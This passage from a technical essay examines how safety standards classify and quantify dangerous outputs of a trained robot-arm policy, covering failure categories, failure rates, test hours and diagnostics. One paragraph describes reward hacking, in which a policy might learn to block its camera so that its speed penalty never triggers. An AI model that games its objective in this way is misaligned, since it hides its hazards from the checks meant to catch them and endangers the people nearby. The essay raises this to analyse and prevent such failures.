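Part of this chain still applies when a trained policy controls the appliance. The developers of the kitchen robot arm can write a requirement that it not exceed 0.25 m/s while a person is near, and they can test the arm against it. The program that runs the network can also follow the rules, but its module design would be the same for every network of the same shape. Static analysis of this program therefore gives the same result whether the weights make the arm safe or dangerous.

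The middle of the chain is missing a module design for the weights. A reviewer can manage without it when there is only one weight. In the policy max(0, *w* × *d*) with *w* = 0.5, a reviewer can see that the arm exceeds 0.25 m/s only if the nearest person is more than half a metre away, so the weight meets the requirement if "near" means within half a metre.

This becomes impossible as the network grows. Each max(0, …) neuron either passes on its sum or outputs zero, so 100 neurons have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Each combination gives a different formula for the speed. Many combinations can never occur, but too many remain for a reviewer to check by hand. The annex advises developers to keep the number of possible paths through a module small and the relation between its inputs and outputs as simple as possible. The loops that run the network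 have few paths, but the network's outputs depend on its inputs in a complicated way.

Instead of a module design, the developers have a record of how the weights were produced, including the measure that scored the policy's actions, the situations in training and the test results. The scoring measure is the closest thing to a specification, because it penalised fast motion near people. However, it describes what the developers rewarded during training, and the finished weights may not satisfy it in every situation. The test results cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. Because reviewers can't read a rule in the weights to check untested inputs, as they can in hand-written code, much more depends on whether the tests included a cook reaching in from behind a cupboard door.

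The appliance standard requires a description of the compiler and its settings. The compiler is the tool that translates source code into machine instructions. IEC 61508-3 goes further and, according to its scope, sets requirements for support tools used to develop and configure a safety system. Training software seems to be such a tool. But while an engineer can compare a compiler's output with the source code a programmer wrote, training software produces the behaviour itself, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

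Changes to a trained policy are also harder to control. To correct the fryer, the manufacturer writes a request that states the hazard (the softening bracket), the change (from 260 to 206) and the reason (swapped digits). The impact analysis then covers one constant. To correct the arm, the developers might add 500 simulated cooks who reach around cupboard doors and continue the training, which could change nearly every weight. The checks that the annex suggests after a modification include rechecking the changed modules, rechecking the modules they affect and revalidating the complete system. Because all of the arm's learned behaviour is in the module that changed, the developers would have to test all of it again, including the situations that the old weights handled safely.

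## Is a trained policy's dangerous output a fault, and of which kind?

When the kitchen arm swings its pan past the cook at 1 m/s, it breaks its limit of 0.25 m/s even though it executes the released weights correctly. The manufacturer's engineers have to decide what went wrong before they can repair it. They could record a random hardware fault, a systematic fault that arose in training, a functional insufficiency (a category from car safety), or no fault at all.

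### A random hardware fault

The swing looks random to anyone in the kitchen, because the arm behaved well for months and then moved too fast once, on a day nobody could have predicted. Across many thousands of arms, the manufacturer might even count about the same number of swings each year, as it would with failing chips. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aircraft, railway and car industries, also calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", meaning governed by chance, and contrasts them with classical software.

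That description fits the training. Training usually starts from random weights, and Salay and colleagues note that it may produce a different result each time, even with the same training set. But once the developers freeze the weights, this source of chance is gone, and the only random event was the cook reaching around the cupboard door. IEC's definition of a random hardware failure also requires a degradation mechanism in the hardware, and this arm has none.

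Engineers can check whether a flipped bit or the released policy caused the swing by replaying the recorded sensor readings on a new arm. The new arm will make the same swing if the policy caused it and will move slowly if a flipped bit did.

Ordinary software can also fail in ways that look random. In a race condition, two parts of a program running at the same time use the same variable, and the result depends on which gets there first. An oven with this defect might skip its temperature check once in 10,000 starts. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives a race condition as an example of a systematic failure and argues that methods developed for random failures do little to uncover the design issues behind it.

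The distinction is harder to draw when a sensor ages. Suppose the arm's distance sensor drifts until it reads 10 cm too far, and the policy's training included no drifted readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the sensors that observe a car's surroundings, classes a light detector's lost sensitivity as a random hardware failure, a firmware crash as a systematic fault and dirt on a radar cover as a performance limitation. The class of a miscalibration due to ageing depends on the safety analysis. It would be sensible to record the arm's sensor drift and the policy's poor response to it as separate faults, because replacing the sensor fixes only the drift.

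### A systematic fault

The table applies each part of IEC's definition of a systematic failure to the slow cooker with the 16-bit timer and to the arm. ISO/IEC also uses this definition in its technical report TR 5469.

| Part of the definition | Slow cooker | Kitchen arm |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | The cooker stays on after 20 hours | The arm moves at 1 m/s near a person |
| Deterministic relation | Every cooker does this whenever someone leaves it on that long | Every arm with these weights does this for the same readings |
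| A certain cause | The counter is too small | Something in the data, the objective or the training |
| Only a modification eliminates it | A new program | New weights, or another change to the design |

A frozen policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same readings. Its actions can still be unpredictable, because an arm that swings too fast near a cook might have slowed down properly if the cook had stood 2 cm further left. Exactly the same readings will probably never recur in a kitchen, so an investigator needs the arm's log to reproduce the swing. Two types of chip may also round the last digit differently, which could change the action in a borderline case.

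The relation is weaker if the arm keeps learning in the customer's home. Each arm then has its own θ, and a swing on one arm may not be reproducible on any other. ISO/IEC warns that this kind of continuous improvement undermines verification, because the behaviour moves away from what the developers tested.

**A certain cause.** This is the hardest part to apply, because nobody can point to a wrong line as they can in the cooker's program. Delseny and colleagues describe three sources of error in learning, where "error" means the distance between two functions and not a wrong internal state:

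- Approximation error comes from the choice of model. A network may be too small to represent the safe behaviour at all.
- Estimation error comes from the training set, which is only a sample. It may contain too few cooks behind cupboard doors.
- Optimization error comes from the training algorithm, which may settle on poor weights although the network and the data allowed better ones.

A policy that learns from rewards rather than labelled examples can also go wrong through its objective. Salay and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that avoids the penalty for driving too close to other cars by exploiting a weakness in its sensors. Likewise, if the arm's penalty applies only when the camera sees a person, training could favour motions in which the pan blocks the camera. Salay and colleagues argue that such hazards may be unique to machine learning but can be traced to faults,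 and so fit the existing guidelines of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars.

Developers can look for the cause by changing one part of the training setup at a time and retraining. Suppose they train ten policies on the original data from different random starting weights, and nine of them make the swing. They then add 500 simulated cooks who reach around doors and train ten more, and none makes it. The cause was very probably the missing data. If only three of the first ten had made the swing, chance in the training run would have contributed too, and a single retraining would be weak evidence of the cause.

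Every training set is finite, so every policy will be wrong somewhere, even if the developers followed the best known practice. These errors can still be faults under IEC's definition, which requires a cause but not a mistake by anyone, and "too few examples of this situation" is a cause. ISO/IEC takes a similar view when it writes that models derived from data without important cases "are incorrect". TR 5469 also includes a section on process failure mode and effects analysis for offline training. Manufacturers use this method to examine how each step of a production process could go wrong, and applying it to training means treating the weights as the product of a process that can be faulty. The report considers vulnerability to random hardware failures separately, under physical testing.

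**Only a modification eliminates the swing.** Restarting the arm, replacing its circuit board or reloading the weights does not. Retraining or replacing the policy can, as can telling users to switch the arm off while the cupboard is open. The definition covers all of these, since it includes changes to operating procedures. Each failure that the developers find and fix meets the definition, but the new policy may still have others, because retraining can remove this swing and introduce another at a different angle.

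### When the policy draws its actions at random

Some policies don't compute one action for each set of readings. They compute a range of likely actions, and the program picks one at random, which helps during training because the policy tries different things. A common form is

*a* = μ_θ(*s*) + σ_θ(*s*) × *z*

where μ is the average action, σ is the typical spread around it, and *z* is a random number from the bell-shaped normal distribution. Suppose that for some position of the cook, the policy gives μ = 0.15 m/s and σ = 0.04 m/s. The arm exceeds 0.25 m/s whenever *z* is above 2.5, which happens in about 0.6% of draws. At ten draws a second, that is about once every 16 seconds.

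These excessive speeds are random, but they are not hardware faults. Nothing has degraded, and the random number generator works as designed. The chance is 0.6% in every new arm, and replacing the circuit board doesn't change it. If a stuck bit in the generator made *z* too large all the time, that would be a random hardware fault, and replacing the part would fix it.

Sampling makes the word "deterministic" harder to apply. Many programs calculate their random numbers from a stored starting value, the seed. With the same seed, weights and readings, the arm repeats its motion exactly, so the failure is deterministic if the seed counts as one of the conditions. If the random numbers come from electrical noise, there is no seed, but an engineer can record each *z* and replay it to reproduce the motion.

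One could object that *z* is not a real condition, since nobody in the kitchen controls or observes it. The weights and readings would then determine only the probability of a failure. That failure would be neither a random hardware failure, because no part degraded, nor strictly systematic. It makes more sense to read the definition of a systematic failure as requiring that the cause determine this probability. Khlaaf's race condition, which may or may not occur on a given run, fits only under a similar reading.

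The part about modification also supports calling the failure systematic, because the designers can remove it. They can make the finished arm use the average action, which is 0.15 m/s here, or redraw any *z* above 2, which caps the speed at 0.23 m/s in this position. Neither change helps if the average itself is too high, as it is when the cook reaches around the door.

### A functional insufficiency

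Salay and colleagues analysed ISO 26262 in 2017 and found that its methods fit machine learning poorly. The standard lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual units of code, and about 40% of those 34 do not apply to a learned component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a neural network. The standard also relies on a complete specification of each component, which a training set cannot provide. Where a full specification is impossible, Salay and colleagues recommended a partial one, such as a pedestrian's height being under 9 feet, to filter out false detections. They also advised against using one network for a whole system, such as from raw sensor data to steering in a car, and the kitchen arm's policy is also a single network for the whole task.

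They also proposed widening the standard's definition of a hazard to include harm without any malfunction, such as when a driver trusts the automation too much and stops watching the road. ISO was already preparing a separate standard for such cases. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in systems that are free of the faults covered by ISO 26262. Its examples include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly, an algorithm that is not robust to variations in sensor input, and unexpected behaviour due to a decision-making algorithm. ISO adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

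*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains the two types of insufficiency. In a specification insufficiency, the specification is incomplete or otherwise contributes to the hazard. In a performance insufficiency, the system's technical capabilities are too limited. The paper applies both types to the component that plans a car's path, so the category covers poor choices of action as well as poor perception. The arm's swing could be either type. It was a specification insufficiency if the developers' list of training situations left out people behind doors, and a performance insufficiency if the list included them and the policy still moved too fast.

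A functional insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances, which ISO calls triggering conditions. The case of the cook behind the door starts as an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes a known hazardous scenario once someone reports the swing, and it stops being hazardous after a successful change to the policy. The goal of the standard is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

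### Burton's causal model

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) connects this idea to the chain of fault, error and failure from Avižienis and colleagues. The model describes how a weakness in a trained network leads to harm. The right-hand column applies it to the arm.

| Step in the model | Kitchen arm |
|---|---|
| Cause | Few training situations with a person reaching around an obstacle |
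| Insufficiency in the model | The policy has not generalised its slowing-down to that angle |
| Triggering condition | The cook reaches around the cupboard door |
| Erroneous output | A command of 1 m/s |
| Insufficient compensation | No later step reduces the speed |
| Safety-related failure | The pan passes the cook's hand at 1 m/s |

Burton notes that hardware and software faults in the platform that runs the network could start a similar chain, and leaves these to IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. The methods in those standards suit the programs that train and run a network, but not performance limitations in the trained network. Burton developed the model for networks that learn from labelled examples and expects the principles could be adapted to reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards.

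The model needs a definition of a wrong output. Since nobody can list the correct output for every input, Burton uses a contract:

for every input *i*, if *A*(*i*) holds, then *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) must hold.

Here *M*(*i*) is the output of the machine learning system, *A* the assumptions about the surroundings, and *G* the guarantees. For the arm, *A* might be "at least one sensor detects the person", and *G* might be "the speed is at most 0.25 m/s if the person is within half a metre". If a sensor picks up the cook's hand beside the door, *A* holds and *G* fails, so the policy has broken its contract. If the door hides the cook from every sensor, *A* does not hold, so the policy has kept its contract. The weakness is in the assumption, and the engineers need another sensor or a door switch.

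### Do the two labels compete?

The case for calling the swing a "functional insufficiency" is that the term describes it accurately, including the role of the circumstances. ISO's overview table of hazard causes also explicitly assigns insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to ISO 21448. However, ISO concedes in the introduction that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but separates the two because they need different measures. ISO 26262 rests on the assumption that the intended function is safe, and its methods are meant to find deviations from that function.

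This reason works well for a car whose designers chose an unwise function. It applies less clearly to the arm, because the intended function includes the 0.25 m/s limit and the swing deviates from it. ISO 21448 still covers the swing because the standard's scope includes performance insufficiencies in the implementation. The boundary between the standards therefore depends partly on whether an engineer regards inadequate weights as a defect in the implementation or as a limit of the technology.

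The later *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) makes the separation more explicit. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies, and its scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors as sources of risk. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. That case is closer to a household appliance than a self-driving car is, although ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles.

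Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how this works for a network that recognises road signs. The developers must meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and "classic systematic faults". For functional insufficiencies, they must trace each AI safety requirement back to a requirement on the system, a critical scenario or a possible cause of the insufficiency. They must also tell the developers of the rest of the car where the network does not meet its requirements. For the arm, that would mean a written warning that the policy is unreliable when someone reaches around an obstacle.

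The word "classic" seems to be a concession that the insufficiencies are systematic in a wider sense. This is a change from 2017, when Salay and colleagues treated faults in the reward function as covered by ISO 26262. The classification may change again, because ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### No fault at all

One could also argue that nothing failed, because the memory, the processor and the program that runs the network meet their specifications, and the weights have no specification to violate. TR 5469 lists the lack of an advance specification as one of the problems in verifying AI. Salay and colleagues suggest that tasks such as recognising a pedestrian may be impossible to specify completely.

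Requirements for learned components are also often statistical. In Hawkins's example, the network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres, so it can miss the sign in one frame and still meet the requirement. If the arm's developers had required the policy to stay below 0.25 m/s in 99.9% of test situations near people, a policy that swung the arm too fast once in 2,000 tests would pass.

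This argument holds for the arm's parts but not for the arm as a whole, because the arm's specification sets an absolute limit of 0.25 m/s and the arm exceeded it. In Hawkins's car, the rest of the system combines many frames before it acts, so one missed frame need not matter, but the kitchen arm acts on every output. A requirement that is reasonable for a component can therefore be too weak when nothing in the appliance makes up for the component's errors.

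If the arm's specification had no speed limit, the swing would not violate it but would still endanger the cook. *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025), which discusses this problem for the safety systems of industrial plants, explains that engineers won't design for a requirement missing from the safety specification, or check for it during verification and validation. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers must consider the harm a system can do while it meets its specification. IEC's definition of a systematic failure supports this view, since it covers failures whose causes can be removed only by changing the documentation.

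### Which label fits, and what it changes

IEC's definitions best support calling the swing a systematic failure. It is deterministically related to the released weights, its cause lies in the data, objective or training, and it persists until someone changes the design. "Functional insufficiency" describes the same fault more precisely and implies that the usual measures against systematic faults will not be enough.

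| Label | Likely response | Other arms of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random hardware fault | Replace the circuit board | Unchanged |
| Systematic fault | Find the cause and change the design | All need the change |
| Functional insufficiency | As for a systematic fault, and search for other triggering conditions | All need the change |
| No fault | Close the report | Unchanged |

Mislabeling the fault could therefore leave every arm of that product model in use with the same dangerous policy. The repaired arm would probably also come back to the manufacturer, because its new board would run the old weights.

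The label given to a dangerous output can also affect an appliance's software class. Under the 2007 test, the arm's policy would be Class C, because it sets the speed and nothing after it limits the motion. A manufacturer could argue for a lower class, which requires fewer safeguards, by maintaining that a correctly computed swing is not a failure.

The older Class B wording excludes software faults, and a fault in the weights counts as a software fault. Under that wording, a Class B function is therefore not meant to protect the cook from the policy's mistakes, even if it passes every test in the fault table.

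## Can a policy's dangerous outputs be given a failure rate?

Manufacturers can measure how often a memory chip fails and compare that rate with a target. If the kitchen arm's swing is a systematic failure, doing the same for it seems impossible, because the IEC holds that the probability of such failures cannot in general be quantified. Engineers disagree about whether learned components are an exception.

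### A share of the failure budget

A failure budget is the maximum rate or probability of dangerous failure allowed for a safety function, which designers divide among the function's parts. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) proposes reserving part of this budget for the learned component. Braband and Schäbe argue that because machine learning fits a statistical model to data, some of its decisions will be wrong, and an assessor should count those errors along with the random failures.

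Braband and Schäbe's example uses safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of the four levels that IEC 61508 assigns to safety functions. A SIL 1 function that acts only on demand may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe split this failure probability of 0.1 into 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for a component that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement.

In a kitchen, such a component might tell hands from utensils by temperature. Suppose that hands average 33 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the component treats anything below 30 °C as a utensil. If the temperatures follow a normal distribution, it misses 2.3% of hands. However, the developers can only estimate the average and standard deviation from a sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore calculate the error from unfavourable values of both, and add an allowance for the chance that the true values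 are worse still. They assign 0.025 to the calculated error and 0.025 to the allowance. If the unfavourable standard deviation were 1.6 °C, the component would miss 3% of hands, more than the 2.5% assigned to the calculated error. The developers would then have to collect more measurements or lower the threshold.

In *VEDLIoT*, a description of a European project on deep learning in connected devices, Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) also write that the assumption that software has only systematic faults no longer holds for deep learning, because there is no absolute guarantee that a network will perform as intended. They don't propose a share of the budget. Delseny and colleagues think learned components have both systematic and random errors. They argue that if software standards recognised the random ones, the specification should state an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware.

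Khlaaf objects that hardware failure rates are based on measured failures of parts whose functions engineers understand well, which is not the case for a learned model. Analysing parts one at a time also misses failures that arise only from the behaviour of the whole system. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue similarly against failure rates for any software. Software does not corrode or suffer fatigue, so they would tell a mechanical engineer that its reliability is either 1 or 0. They add that the standards disagree, since IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while the aviation software standard DO-178C warns that software levels do not imply failure rates.

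Kaiser and colleagues give a weak reason, since most hand-written programs also lack an absolute guarantee. The example from Braband and Schäbe is more convincing, but its randomness is mostly outside the component. A component with a fixed threshold will classify an object at 29.5 °C as a utensil every time, but the temperature varies from one hand to the next.

### A rate for a stated mix of situations

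Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, take a position between the two sides. Writing at NASA in the early 1990s, they agreed that software is either correct or incorrect and that its faults are present from the start. But its surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable order, so the errors appear at unpredictable times. If a program receives *K* inputs an hour and each has a probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

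1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Kpt*).

This is the formula for a chip with a constant failure rate λ = *Kp*. A chip's λ describes how its material degrades, whereas *Kp* describes how often the program receives an input from its surroundings that it handles wrongly.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a study from NASA's Ames Research Center, writes *p* for a learned model as a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

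*p* = Σ **1**(*x*) × Pr(*x*).

Here **1**(*x*) is 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. The weights of a frozen policy determine **1**(*x*), so the only randomness is in which *x* occurs. Pr(*x*) depends on the kitchen and the people in it.

A policy has a failure rate only for a stated mix of kitchens. Suppose the arm moves too fast only when someone reaches around an open cupboard door at one particular angle. This might happen once in 100 million operating hours in a kitchen with the cupboard on the far wall, and once in 10,000 hours in a kitchen with the cupboard beside the arm. Two arms with the same policy weights would then have failure rates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

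### Misses on a taxiway

Pai uses this idea to derive a requirement for a network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. Pai's safety analysis allows the component to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6. Pai then asks how often the network may miss the sign in a single image.

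The calculation treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability *p*. The component fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The component reaches the limit at about *p* = 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 and uses half of the difference as the tolerance for testing. About 26,400 independent images are enough for the measured miss rate to be wrong by more than 0.012 with a probability of at most one in 1,000.

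Pai includes the network's misses in a fault tree alongside random hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice. Pai also describes the network as deterministic and systematic. Treating its misses as random is consistent with that description because they are random only in the sense that the images are.

The assumption of independent trials is the weak point, because 12 successive images of one sign look much alike. Suppose that one sign in ten has faded paint and the network misses it in all 12 images but finds every other sign in every image. The miss rate per image is still 0.1, as required, but the component fails at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

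Pai accepts that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to set the requirements. Testers must then check the component against those requirements with realistic, correlated images. This division is reasonable, but it means the miss rate per image is not enough evidence alone. Testers must also count how often the whole component misses a sign, and at 2 in 10,000 that takes many more approaches to signs.

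### How many hours a test needs

Suppose the arm's manufacturer wants to show that dangerous swings occur less than once in a million hours, for a stated mix of kitchens. It runs the arm for *n* hours and sees none. If the true rate is λ, the chance of such a clean test is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

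To bring 3/*n* down to one in a million, the manufacturer needs 3 million hours without a dangerous swing. That is about 342 years for one arm working day and night, or 125 days for 1,000 arms.

IEC 61508-7 contains a table based on this kind of reasoning, which Daniels and Tudor reprint. In the table, SIL 1 in continuous use needs 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, and SIL 4 needs 3 billion. Braband and Schäbe quote a tenth of the SIL 4 figure and still conclude that manufacturers find it hard to accumulate that many hours.

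Claims of modest reliability are much easier to support. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2020) quotes an estimate that it takes about 200 days to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours with 99% confidence. Bishop adds that the British nuclear industry uses statistical testing for safety-critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a clean test implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion of the software, the chance of *t* more hours without failure after *t₀* clean hours is

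*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

After 3 million clean hours, the chance of another 3 million is therefore one half. A fleet of 100,000 arms, each used for 1,000 hours a year, accumulates 3 million hours in about 11 days. The chance that the fleet gets through its first year without a dangerous swing is 3/103, or about 3%. Even if the true rate is exactly one dangerous swing per million hours, the fleet will produce about 100 a year.

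A manufacturer that wants to expect no more than one swing a year from this fleet needs a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Demonstrating that rate takes 300 million hours of testing, or 34 years with 1,000 test arms. Butler and Finelli consider rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour infeasible to demonstrate with this kind of testing. In their example, a flight system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, and 10,000 copies would run for an expected 114 years before the first failure. Appliance failures are usually less severe than aircraft failures, but appliances sell in much larger numbers, so a similar difficulty can arise.

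### Testing encounters in a simulator

The arm can hurt people only when they are near it, so the developers could test only encounters with people. If people approach the arm twice an hour, one swing in a million hours is one in 2 million encounters, and the test needs 6 million encounters without a failure. A simulator that runs one encounter per second would finish in 69 days, and 100 computers would finish in less than a day. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process test inputs quickly.

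In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. The remaining doubts concern the test harness, which generates the inputs, and the oracle, which decides whether each output was correct. The oracle for the arm can be simple, because it only has to compare a speed with 0.25 m/s near a person. The harness is harder to get right, because it must make simulated cooks reach around cupboard doors as often as real ones do, and in the same ways. Developers who overlooked this situation when assembling the training data may well overlook it in the simulator too, and 6 million encounters without it provide no evidence about it.

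Littlewood and Strigini also correct a common misreading of their 1993 paper. The limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect, and they never proposed a fixed number for it.

### When the policy changes during the test

If a test reveals a dangerous swing, the developers will want to retrain the policy. Daniels and Tudor argue that the count of hours must then start again, unless the developers can justify why the change does not invalidate the earlier data. One swing in *n* hours still gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7/*n* on the failure rate, so 4.7 million hours would be enough for the target. But this bound applies to the policy that made the swing, which the manufacturer no longer intends to sell.

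Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing hand-written software can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the repair can make the program. Retraining can change nearly every weight in a policy, so it is hard to justify counting any test hours from earlier versions. If the manufacturer releases new weights every 30 days and tests them on 1,000 arms in that time, each version gets 720,000 hours. That supports a bound of only about four failures per million hours, and by then the next version has replaced it.

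### Homes that differ from the test homes

If the manufacturer tests only in kitchens with the cupboard on the far wall, 3 million hours of testing will produce an average of 0.03 swings, so the arm has a 97% chance of passing. A customer with a cupboard beside the arm will get an average of one swing every 10,000 hours.

A representative sample of kitchens avoids this mistake but does not help that customer much. Suppose 1% of homes have the cupboard beside the arm. The average over all homes is about one dangerous swing in a million hours, in line with the target. In the affected homes, though, an arm that runs 1,000 hours a year has about a one in ten chance of swinging too fast near somebody each year. A fleet average can look acceptable while most of the risk falls on a few households, so the manufacturer should also estimate the rate for the worst kind of home it expects.

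Homes also change after the test, as people renovate kitchens and toddlers start to walk. Pai deals with this by tying the failure probability to a period in which the mix of inputs is stable. Daniels and Tudor give an example in which only the calendar changes. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

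Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that the examples in their paper do not satisfy the conditions for a Bernoulli process, which is a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. On that view, the leap-year program is a reason to check the conditions rather than reject the model. The reply is fair, but it leaves the manufacturer with the harder job of showing that the conditions hold in thousands of kitchens it has never seen.

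### Hours that repeat each other

A frozen policy is deterministic, so repeating a test with the same readings adds no evidence. If a test rig moves a dummy hand through the same 20 positions for 3 million hours, the developers have tested 20 situations, plus whatever small variations the sensors added.

Conditions within a home also repeat. Suppose the manufacturer places arms in 1,000 randomly chosen homes, runs them for 125 days and sees no dangerous swing. The test covers 3 million hours, but only the 1,000 homes are clearly independent. Applied to homes, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of homes in which the arm would move too fast at some point in 125 days. If the cooks in those homes reach around the door at the same angle every morning and the arm swings dangerously each time, the average rate over all homes could be 0.003 swings per day, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ per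 hour. This is 125 times the bound the manufacturer would calculate by treating the 3 million hours as independent.

Many short tests cannot replace a few long ones if a failure takes time to develop. If a million of the slow cookers with the 16-bit timer ran for ten hours each, they would accumulate 10 million failure-free hours, because the counter returns to zero only after 18 hours. Daniels and Tudor use a similar counter as an example.

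The simplest policies do not have this problem. As Pai notes for the sign detector, a network without feedback loops responds only to the current input. A policy that remembers earlier readings can have the problem, and so can an arm whose sensor slowly collects grease.

### One flaw in every unit

A hardware failure rate can also be used to predict how much the number of failures will vary from year to year, because chips in different homes fail independently. If each of 100,000 arms has a dangerous hardware failure rate of one in a million hours, the fleet will have about 100 failures a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years.

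Now suppose that the hardware is perfect, but the manufacturer believes there is a 1% chance that the weights contain a flaw that causes a swing once in 10,000 hours, and a 99% chance that they contain no flaw. The expected rate is again one in a million hours, and the expected number of swings is again 100 a year. But the fleet will have either no swings or about 10,000 a year, because every arm has the same weights.

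The two cases look the same in a failure budget that adds up average rates, as in the division by Braband and Schäbe. But in the second case, the manufacturer would have to consider stopping the whole fleet after the first confirmed report.

A test of 3 million hours would produce about 300 swings and almost certainly reveal this flaw, provided the situation that triggers it is as common in the test as it is later. The test would miss the flaw if the trigger did not exist yet. For example, the policy might fail to slow down for a new kind of oven glove that becomes popular the following winter. Many arms would then start to move too fast in the same few weeks, after years without a report.

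### No rate in the appliance classes

Unlike safety integrity levels, appliance classes have no permitted number of dangerous failures per hour in their definitions or fault tables, as Intertek, Texas Instruments and VDE describe them. The 99.6% that Renesas gives for fixed memory in Class C does not limit how often memory errors occur.

Braband and Schäbe propose giving a trained policy a share of the failure-rate budget for SIL 1, but Class B therefore has no such budget for a manufacturer to divide. Three million hours without a failure would not exempt the manufacturer from any row of the fault table.

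## Why do self-tests and duplicate channels miss a correctly computed dangerous output?

Most of the checks in the fault tables concern worn or damaged hardware. According to ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety concentrated on random hardware failures until programmable systems arrived, then shifted its focus to systematic failures. The hardware checks miss both the kitchen arm's swing and the air fryer's wrong temperature limit because the reference they check against contains the mistake. For the arm, that reference is the released policy.

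The argument is easier to check in symbols. The manufacturer released the policy π_θ. Let *f* be the function that the arm's hardware actually computes. A hardware diagnostic tests whether

*f* = π_θ.

It usually tests this in pieces, for example by comparing the weights with a checksum or the clock with a crystal. Danger is a different condition. Let *a* be the action and *e* the surroundings, including where the cook's hand really is. The action is dangerous if

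(*a*, *e*) ∈ *H*,

where *H* is the set of hazardous combinations. For the arm, *H* contains every speed above 0.25 m/s combined with a person within half a metre.

1. The diagnostic's result depends on whether *f* matches π_θ, and otherwise only on chance disturbances, such as electrical noise during the test.
2. If the hardware executes the policy exactly, only a chance disturbance can trip the diagnostic. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate, α.
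3. Neither *a* nor *e* appears in the condition that the diagnostic tests, so α is the same for dangerous and harmless actions.
4. Therefore P(trip | exact execution, dangerous action) = P(trip | exact execution, harmless action) = α.

Suppose the check that runs during a swing has a false-alarm probability α of 10⁻⁹. In a fleet that makes 100 dangerous swings a year, the self-tests would stop about one of them every 10 million years. A poor diagnostic with α = 1% would stop one dangerous swing in 100, but it would also stop one harmless movement in 100.

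The third step may not hold exactly. A fast swing draws a large motor current, which could lower the supply voltage and reset the processor, so a diagnostic might trip more often during fast movements. But it would do so whether or not anyone was in the kitchen, and only after the arm had started to move.

### An undamaged arm at 0.42 m/s

A policy with two parameters is enough to show that exact execution and safety are separate properties. The policy commands a speed of 0.8 × *d* + 0.1, where *d* is the distance to the nearest person in metres. 32-bit floating point stores the weight 0.8 as 1.6 × 2⁻¹. Flipping the lowest exponent bit changes the power of two to 2⁰ and the weight to 1.6. Flipping the next exponent bit instead changes the power to 2⁻³ and the weight to 0.2.

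The table assumes that a second channel runs an identical copy of the policy and that any bit flip affects only the first channel.

| Weight in memory | Distance | Speed | Above 0.25 m/s? | Checksum | Second channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as released | 0.1 m | 0.18 m/s | No | Passes | Agrees |
| 0.8, as released | 0.4 m | 0.42 m/s | Yes | Passes | Agrees |
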